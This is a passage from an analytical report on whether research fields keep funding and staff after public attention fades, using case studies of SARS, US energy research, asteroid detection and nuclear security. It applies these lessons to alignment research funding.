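The estimate could be too high, because NIH staff told Myers that they often use these requests to fill gaps, which tend to exist where few scientists want to work. It could be too low for requests that began with a lobbying campaign, since lobbying tends to favour diseases with promising science. Myers's published paper suggests that targeted grants may more than repay their additional cost, because more productive scientists apply for them.

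At the biomedical price of $1 million per scientist per year, Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for about $40 million of research would have moved 40 scientists by one standard deviation for one year. That price is a poor guide to alignment research, because a single piece of laboratory equipment often costs more than $100,000, while anyone with a modest computing budget can download a language model and start experimenting on it. Alignment training programmes also recruit many people who have no laboratory or research group to give up.

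Companies can also tell their employees what to work on, an option the NIH lacks. When OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in 2024, it assigned the remaining members to other groups without offering anyone four times the funding. Because reassigning people is easy, a company can quickly build up or break up an alignment team.

The number of safety papers jumped at the 2024 conferences, although few acknowledged money from safety donors and Myers found that changing topic is expensive. The most likely explanation is that most authors didn't move far, because the new models had brought safety problems closer to their existing work. Someone who already studied how to fool image classifiers could learn to fool chatbots, and someone who trained language models could study how to train them on human preferences.

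This would also explain why so few of the papers were about deception, control or dangerous capabilities. Those topics were further from what most machine-learning researchers knew, and public alarm alone wasn't enough to get many people to switch to them. Myers's results suggest that donors who want more work on these topics should look for researchers whose work is already closest to them, and expect to pay a lot for anyone else.

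Physicists face similar barriers. Gautheron (2023) found that how much they would have to learn affected how they redistributed their effort among research areas. Their connections also affected this, especially for moves between very different areas. Physicists with more diverse connections changed their interests more, while those with more of what Gautheron calls "power" kept more stable research agendas. On this evidence, persuading a few eminent professors that AI is dangerous might do less to change what they study than advocates hope.

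### Does the work suffer when people move?

Scientists may be right to resist changing subjects. A 2025 study in *Nature* of millions of papers and patents found that the further researchers moved from their earlier work, the less likely their new work was to become highly cited for its field and year. The study called this the pivot penalty, and measured how far a researcher had moved by comparing the journals cited in their new and earlier papers. The penalty appeared in nearly every field and had grown over five decades. It also applied to researchers who turned to COVID-19, despite the intense public attention to that subject.

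An earlier study, *Become a better you* (2021), reached the opposite conclusion. It grouped scientists by how much they had changed direction between their early and late papers, and compared the average citations of the two sets of papers. Those who changed more had larger gains. The paper discusses the possibility that some of them moved into a "hot" field where everyone gets more citations, but it reports a strong positive correlation in all its comparisons.

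*Become a better you* compares scientists with their younger selves, so it would miss anyone whose career ended after a bad change of direction, because they would have no late papers to include. The *Nature* study compares a paper with others in the same field and year, so moving to a popular subject doesn't by itself count as success. The *Nature* comparison is more useful for alignment, because what matters there is whether newcomers do good alignment research, not whether changing fields raises their citation counts.

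Safety articles get more citations on average than other AI articles, so a researcher could gain citations by switching to safety even if their work was weaker than the specialists'. A surge of newcomers after publicity would then add less to the field than one would expect from the number of papers. But citations are a rough measure of quality, and newcomers' disadvantage may be smaller in a subject as young as language-model safety, where the specialists have only a few years' head start.

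The penalty also affects people who haven't yet started a career. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found that applicants for doctoral places fared worse when they tried to enter a different discipline. Those who got in were less likely to graduate and no more likely than others to produce exceptional work. Lost reputation can't be the whole reason, because applicants have little reputation to lose. Missing training, or admissions committees' doubts about their fit, may also matter.

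The penalty was about three quarters smaller for applicants recommended by someone who published in the new discipline. This is only suggestive evidence that recommendations help, since researchers presumably recommend the applicants who already know the subject best. Still, it is consistent with the importance of personal recommendations and experienced supervisors in alignment training. Public attention can make a physicist or a software engineer want to work on alignment, but someone already in the field has to teach them and vouch for them.

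## Case histories of fields that gained or lost public attention

Case histories show what remains of a field ten or twenty years after the public loses interest better than comparisons of hundreds of diseases do, though those comparisons can show whether lobbying brings in funding. Four case histories bear on alignment research: coronavirus research after SARS, American energy research after the 1973 oil shock, the search for dangerous asteroids, and nuclear-security work after its largest private donor left.

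### Coronavirus research after SARS

SARS, a lung disease caused by a new coronavirus, spread from China in 2002 and 2003 and killed more than 770 people. The US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases increased its funding for SARS research about tenfold, according to Quartz's *How US science funding could have prepared us for Covid-19*. Drug companies also began projects. Fortune (2020) reported that Sanofi and other companies had shelved these projects or given them low priority once the outbreak was over, and were now returning to the work.

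| Date | Support for research on SARS and its relatives |
|---|---|
| Before 2003 | Up to $5 million a year from the US institute |
| 2003 | $51 million |
| After the outbreak | Companies shelve their projects |
| 2013 | The institute offers new money after MERS, a related virus, appears in Saudi Arabia |
| 2016 | A SARS vaccine is ready for human trials, but nobody will pay for them |
| February 2020 | At least a dozen firms are working on vaccines or drugs for COVID-19 |

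A Texas team led by Peter Hotez and Maria Elena Bottazzi developed the 2016 vaccine. Texas Monthly's *Inside the Frantic and Frustrating Race to Develop a COVID-19 Vaccine* (2020) reports that by then interest and funding had shifted to MERS, Ebola and Zika. "We tried like heck to see if we could get investors or grants," Hotez told NBC News, as KHOU reported.

Funding appears to have outlasted the news coverage. The team started in 2011, eight years after the outbreak, and its laboratory work was funded for five years, though the disease had long been out of the news. Support ran out when the research became expensive. *The allocation of US$105 billion in global funding from G20 countries*, which covers infectious-disease research from 2000 to 2017, puts the median award at $1 million for clinical trials and $0.2 million for pre-clinical work.

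A trial had also become less useful because, with no SARS patients, a company would have had no customers and no ordinary way to test whether the vaccine prevented the disease. Public attention, the threat and the market had all disappeared, so we can't tell from this case which mattered most.

Much of the knowledge survived. Baylor College of Medicine credits the SARS work with giving the team time-saving methods for a COVID-19 vaccine, and PATH's *Could a vaccine candidate for SARS also prevent COVID-19?* describes a new collaboration to revive the old candidate. The spike protein design in the Moderna and Pfizer vaccines came from research on MERS. Hotez thought the SARS vaccine could have been ready for testing against the new virus if someone had funded the trials. The vaccine might not have worked, but without that funding researchers lost the chance to find out early.

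Research with a broader title was less exposed to a loss of public attention, because it doesn't lose its purpose when one virus stops spreading. *A Strategy for International Cooperation in the COVID-19 Pandemic Era* lists a University of Maryland project on what determines the outcome of infectious diseases, which spent $19.6 million between 2014 and 2019.

### American energy research after the oil shock

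In October 1973 Arab oil producers declared an embargo, and the price of oil quadrupled. Until then the US government had spent most of its energy research money on nuclear power. *U.S. Federal Investments in Energy R&D* (Dooley, 2008) reports that the government's Office of Coal Research had fewer than two dozen employees in the 1960s. Congress responded to the crisis by creating one energy agency in 1974, another in 1975 and the Department of Energy in 1977. The first federal programmes for solar and geothermal energy also began in 1974, and spending on renewables grew 42-fold in five years.

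The table combines Dooley's figures, which include basic science, with those in the Congressional Research Service's *Renewable Energy R&D Funding History* (2018), which exclude it. Both sets are in billions of dollars adjusted for inflation, but to different years, so figures can be compared only within a column.

| Year | With basic science (2005 dollars) | Energy technologies only (2016 dollars) |
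|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 2.45 | |
| 1979 | | 8.6 (peak) |
| 1980 | 7.47 | |
| 1981 | 6.64 | |
| 1988 | 3.15 | |
| Late 1990s | | about 2.0 a year |
| 2018 | | nearly 4.5 |

By 1988 the government had kept only about 14 percent of the increase since 1974 (0.70 ÷ 5.02). It had abandoned its programmes for breeder reactors, synthetic fuels and large solar demonstrations, which had cost about $22 billion in total.

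GAO's *Energy R&D* (1987), a report by Congress's auditors, gives the Reagan administration's reasons for the cuts: the budget deficit, a wish for smaller government, and a belief that companies should pay for technologies close to market. Congress restored some of the money. Companies mostly didn't make up the rest, partly because cheap oil had made the alternatives less profitable and partly because large demonstration plants were too risky without government support.

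Oil prices explain the rise in the research budget better than its fall. After the first shock, prices were fairly steady until 1979, but the research budget kept growing, as one would expect while the government was still building up programmes. The budget for energy technologies then peaked in the fiscal year that began in October 1978, before the Iranian revolution sent prices up again. The department formally ended its fossil-fuel demonstration programmes in January 1981, when oil was close to its record price, and the sharpest cuts to non-nuclear research came in fiscal 1982 and 1983, well before the price crash of 1986.

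Fading attention doesn't explain the start of the decline very well either. Queues at petrol stations returned in 1979, so energy was in the news just before spending on energy technologies fell. The arrival of a new president with different views about government better explains the timing of the deepest cuts. Over a longer period, oil prices again fit the trend in spending, which reached its lowest point in the late 1990s, when oil was very cheap.

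Some publicity was also harmful. The OECD's *A familiar crisis, a familiar mistake* (2026) attributes part of the fall in member countries' public budgets for energy research to the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986, after which governments retreated from nuclear research. These budgets have only recently returned to their 1981 level, although total government research spending has nearly tripled.

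Comparisons between countries help separate the effect of price from other worries. Cheon and Urpelainen (2012), in *Oil prices and energy technology innovation*, argue that higher prices reinforce whatever system for energy innovation a country already has. In another study, Cheon and Urpelainen found that industrialised countries with reason to worry about their security spent more on energy research when the Middle East's share of the world's oil supply rose. This is evidence that governments feared for supply as well as cost, though their fears may have had little to do with what the public was reading. Party politics also mattered. Baccini and Urpelainen (2012), in *Legislative fractionalization and partisan shifts to the left increase the volatility*, found that public energy research budgets became less stable after shifts to the left but not after shifts to the right. The American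 cuts were an exception, since they followed a shift to the right.

The Department of Energy survived, and its proposed budgets for basic science rose 63 percent between fiscal 1981 and the request for 1987, while those for energy technologies fell 76 percent.

### The search for dangerous asteroids

In July 1994, astronomers around the world watched fragments of Comet Shoemaker–Levy 9 crash into Jupiter. On 3 August, a committee of the House of Representatives asked NASA to catalogue, within ten years, every asteroid and comet wider than a kilometre that crosses the Earth's orbit. NASA had already published a report on such a survey in 1992. It opened a programme office in 1998, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Efforts to Identify Near-Earth Objects and Mitigate Hazards* (2014), but the programme still received only $4 million a year from 2002 to 2009.

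Congress went further in 2005, when it passed a law requiring NASA to find 90 percent of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres wide by 2020. The National Academies' *Interim Report on Near-Earth Object Surveys and Hazard Mitigation Strategies* found that the administration had not asked for new funds for this work and Congress had not appropriated any. *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%* (Dreier, 2019) points out that for five years NASA spent less on the search than on travel for its headquarters staff.

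| Fiscal year | Asteroid budget ($ million) | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 3.7 | Four years after the law |
| 2011 | 7.8 | The White House had asked for 20.8 |
| 2012 | 20.4 | NASA plans to send astronauts to an asteroid |
| 2014 | 40.5 | NASA plans to move an asteroid into orbit around the Moon |
| 2017 | 60 | Congress funds a spacecraft to hit an asteroid |
| 2019 | 157 | NASA formally adopts that mission |
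| 2023 | 135.5 | The mission has succeeded; work continues on a space telescope |

In February 2013 an 18-metre meteor exploded over Chelyabinsk in Russia and injured more than a thousand people. NASA's asteroid budget doubled in fiscal 2014, but Dreier notes that the White House had settled its request before the explosion. NASA had justified the increase by the need to find a suitable asteroid for astronauts to visit. Similarly, Congress probably took an interest in the spacecraft mission because a large laboratory in Maryland was running out of planetary projects.

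The comet and a growing awareness of the danger helped produce requests and laws, but most of the money came when asteroids became useful to someone with a bigger budget. A 2010 National Research Council advisory report also helped by explaining what more money could achieve.

In 2017 NASA gave up the plan to move an asteroid, which had originally justified the increase, but the total budget kept growing. Almost all of the later growth was for spacecraft. The programme that searches for and tracks asteroids had $41 million in 2025, about the same as in 2014 before adjusting for inflation and considerably less after.

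Staff numbers barely changed. One executive ran the programme in 2014. NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025) found only one full-time civil servant overseeing its successor in May 2025, with a contractor and some part-time help. By then, five years after the deadline, NASA had found about 45 percent of the objects the law covered, which was half the target.

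Asteroid funding is still insecure. The next telescope, NEO Surveyor, repeatedly lost out to missions that scientists found more interesting. A funding shortage then delayed its launch from 2026 to 2028 and raised its cost from $1 billion to $1.6 billion. SpacePolicyOnline's *Planetary Decadal Embraces Planetary Defense, Endorses NEO Surveyor* reports that planetary scientists endorsed the telescope in their ten-year plan just as NASA was proposing the delay. NASA projects that total asteroid funding will fall sharply after 2027.

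Asteroids alarmed the public again in early 2025, when the chance that one called 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth in 2032 rose above 1 percent. The Space Review describes the attention as brief, and new observations soon ruled out any serious danger. That May, NASA proposed cancelling a spacecraft's visit to Apophis, an asteroid bigger than the Empire State Building that will pass close to the Earth in 2029, even though six in ten Americans had told Pew in 2023 that watching for asteroids should be a top priority for NASA.

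### Nuclear security after MacArthur

The MacArthur Foundation, a large American charity, had been funding work on international security since 1984, including policy centres, university programmes and campaigns to reduce the risk from nuclear weapons. By its own estimate, it supplied about 45 percent of private funding for civil-society groups in the field. The yearly averages below come from the totals in the foundation's *Nuclear Challenges*.

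| Period | Total ($ million) | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| Three decades before 2015 | 460 | about 15 |
| 2015–2020 | 100 | about 17 |
| 2021–2023 | 30 | 10 |
| From 2024 | Programme closed | |

The MacArthur Foundation announced in early 2021 that it would stop funding nuclear security work, according to Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding*. The foundation's own *Four Decades in Pursuit of a More Peaceful World* explains that the programme had a fixed term and that a review had concluded it would not reach its goals in time. Neither reason has much to do with public opinion. Krepon's *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet* objected to the timing, because American relations with Russia and China were already poor.

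In February 2022 Russia invaded Ukraine, and it later threatened to use nuclear weapons. *A Year of Critical Work and Tough Calls*, by foundation officers Kalionzes and Schlater, describes these events alongside the continuing wind-down. In July 2023 the film *Oppenheimer* brought the story of the atomic bomb to huge audiences, but the foundation still closed the programme that December.

Other donors replaced only part of the money. Toma (2022) put the gap at about $5 million a year, after counting new funders such as Longview. The final grants came to $10 million a year, so the new funders would cover about half. But Toma was writing four months after the invasion, when donors had had little time to respond.

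According to Inside Philanthropy's *MacArthur's Big Bets Are Winding Down*, grantees said that nuclear security was in the most trouble of the fields MacArthur had stopped funding. They blamed its small number of funders and the dangerous state of the world. Grantees who have just lost their main donor aren't neutral, but they would probably have noticed a large increase in funding from other sources.

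The size of the funding gap doesn't show how many researchers lost their jobs. Organisations with other donors could carry on, and MacArthur gave its grantees nearly three years' notice and helped them look for money, whereas FTX's grantees had no warning. Governments' own nuclear-security programmes never depended on MacArthur. Its exit mainly threatened independent research and criticism of those governments, which is harder for governments to replace.

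### What helped these fields survive

| | SARS | Energy | Asteroids | Nuclear security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal mandate | None specific to SARS | Laws creating agencies | A target and a deadline | None for the private groups |
| Payers | Several, which lost interest together | Government, with some industry | Mostly NASA | A few, one of them dominant |
| Paying market | Gone with the virus | For some technologies | None | None |
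| Permanent institution | General health institutes | Department of Energy | A very small office | Some of the grantees |
| What was left | Knowledge and an untested vaccine | About 14% of the increase by 1988 | A much larger budget, now at risk | A smaller field |

A permanent institution is the best predictor that some part of a field will survive, but a poor predictor of how much. The Department of Energy outlived the crisis that led to its creation but lost most of its extra research money. NASA's asteroid office was tiny for a decade, but it already existed when the agency's astronaut programme suddenly needed asteroids, which probably made the new money easier to spend.

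The energy case also allows a better test of the effect of markets. The Reagan administration cut the same department's support for photovoltaic panels and solar thermal power at about the same time. GAO found that the photovoltaic industry, which had strong commercial prospects, did a good deal of research on its own after the cuts. Solar thermal plants, which depended more heavily on the department, suffered much more. A market therefore seems to matter most for which topics survive once government withdraws.

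A field benefits from having several funders if they have different reasons for funding it. After SARS, grant-makers, investors and drug companies all lost interest at about the same time, so having three kinds of funder did little to protect the Texas team.

Legal mandates were the least effective source of money. The 2005 asteroid law brought in no funding for five years. But a mandate can keep a problem on the agenda until somebody finds a reason to fund it. The asteroid law gave auditors a numerical target to hold NASA to, and in 2022 Congress responded to the missed deadline by telling NASA to prioritise the new telescope.

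Four cases are too few to estimate a survival rate. Even if they had been picked at random and exactly two had survived, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 7 to 93 percent. Nobody picks such cases at random, either. The stalled SARS vaccine is famous because another coronavirus appeared, while a stalled vaccine for a virus that never returned would have received little newspaper coverage.

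Other choices would have given a different impression:

- **HIV** would have made lasting support look normal. It received 40 percent of the G20 countries' infectious-disease research money from 2000 to 2017.
- **Ebola** would have made research look even more dependent on emergencies. *Challenges and opportunities for China entering global research and development* found that China's main science foundation approved no Ebola projects before the 2014 outbreak.
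- **The Apollo programme** would have shown a budget falling after success. Issues in Science and Technology's *Reversing the Incredible Shrinking Energy R&D Budget* estimates its extra spending at $127.4 billion, about five times that of the 1970s energy programme.

All four cases are also mainly American, and a country with a different system of budgeting might treat its research programmes differently.

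### Where alignment research stands

Alignment research has no legal mandate like the asteroid law, and one would be hard to write. Astronomers can estimate how many large asteroids exist and therefore roughly what share they have found, but nobody can say what share of the alignment problem is solved. A law could require companies to test their models, but a company might pass the tests without learning much about how to build a model that needs less monitoring. The asteroid law also suggests that a requirement without a budget may achieve little for years.

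Alignment research has more sources of funding than nuclear security did, since governments and companies contribute as well as philanthropists. But its philanthropic funding still depends heavily on one donor. Manifund estimates that Coefficient Giving provides over half of it, a larger share than MacArthur provided for nuclear security. A crash in AI shares could make many of the expected new donors poorer at once, much as the end of SARS removed several funders' reasons to give.

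Commercial demand supports some kinds of alignment research more than others, roughly as it did with solar power. Training on human feedback resembles photovoltaics, which found a large market, while model organisms and designs that are safe from the start are closer to solar thermal plants, which found a much smaller one. Even research with a commercial sponsor can lose support when money gets tight, as corporate ethics teams did.

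The British institute is the strongest candidate for a permanent institution, having already outlasted its parent department. But the Department of Energy also lasted, and its leaders still moved money from large demonstrations to basic science. The British institute could likewise survive but prioritize its work on misuse over alignment.

The SARS comparison is probably too pessimistic in one respect. The virus stopped circulating, whereas AI systems are becoming more capable and more widely used, so funders are unlikely to conclude that the problem has gone away. The stage at which the SARS work stalled is more worrying, because testing an alignment method on the most advanced systems costs far more than trying it on a small model. A loss of interest could stop research at that stage even while smaller experiments continued.
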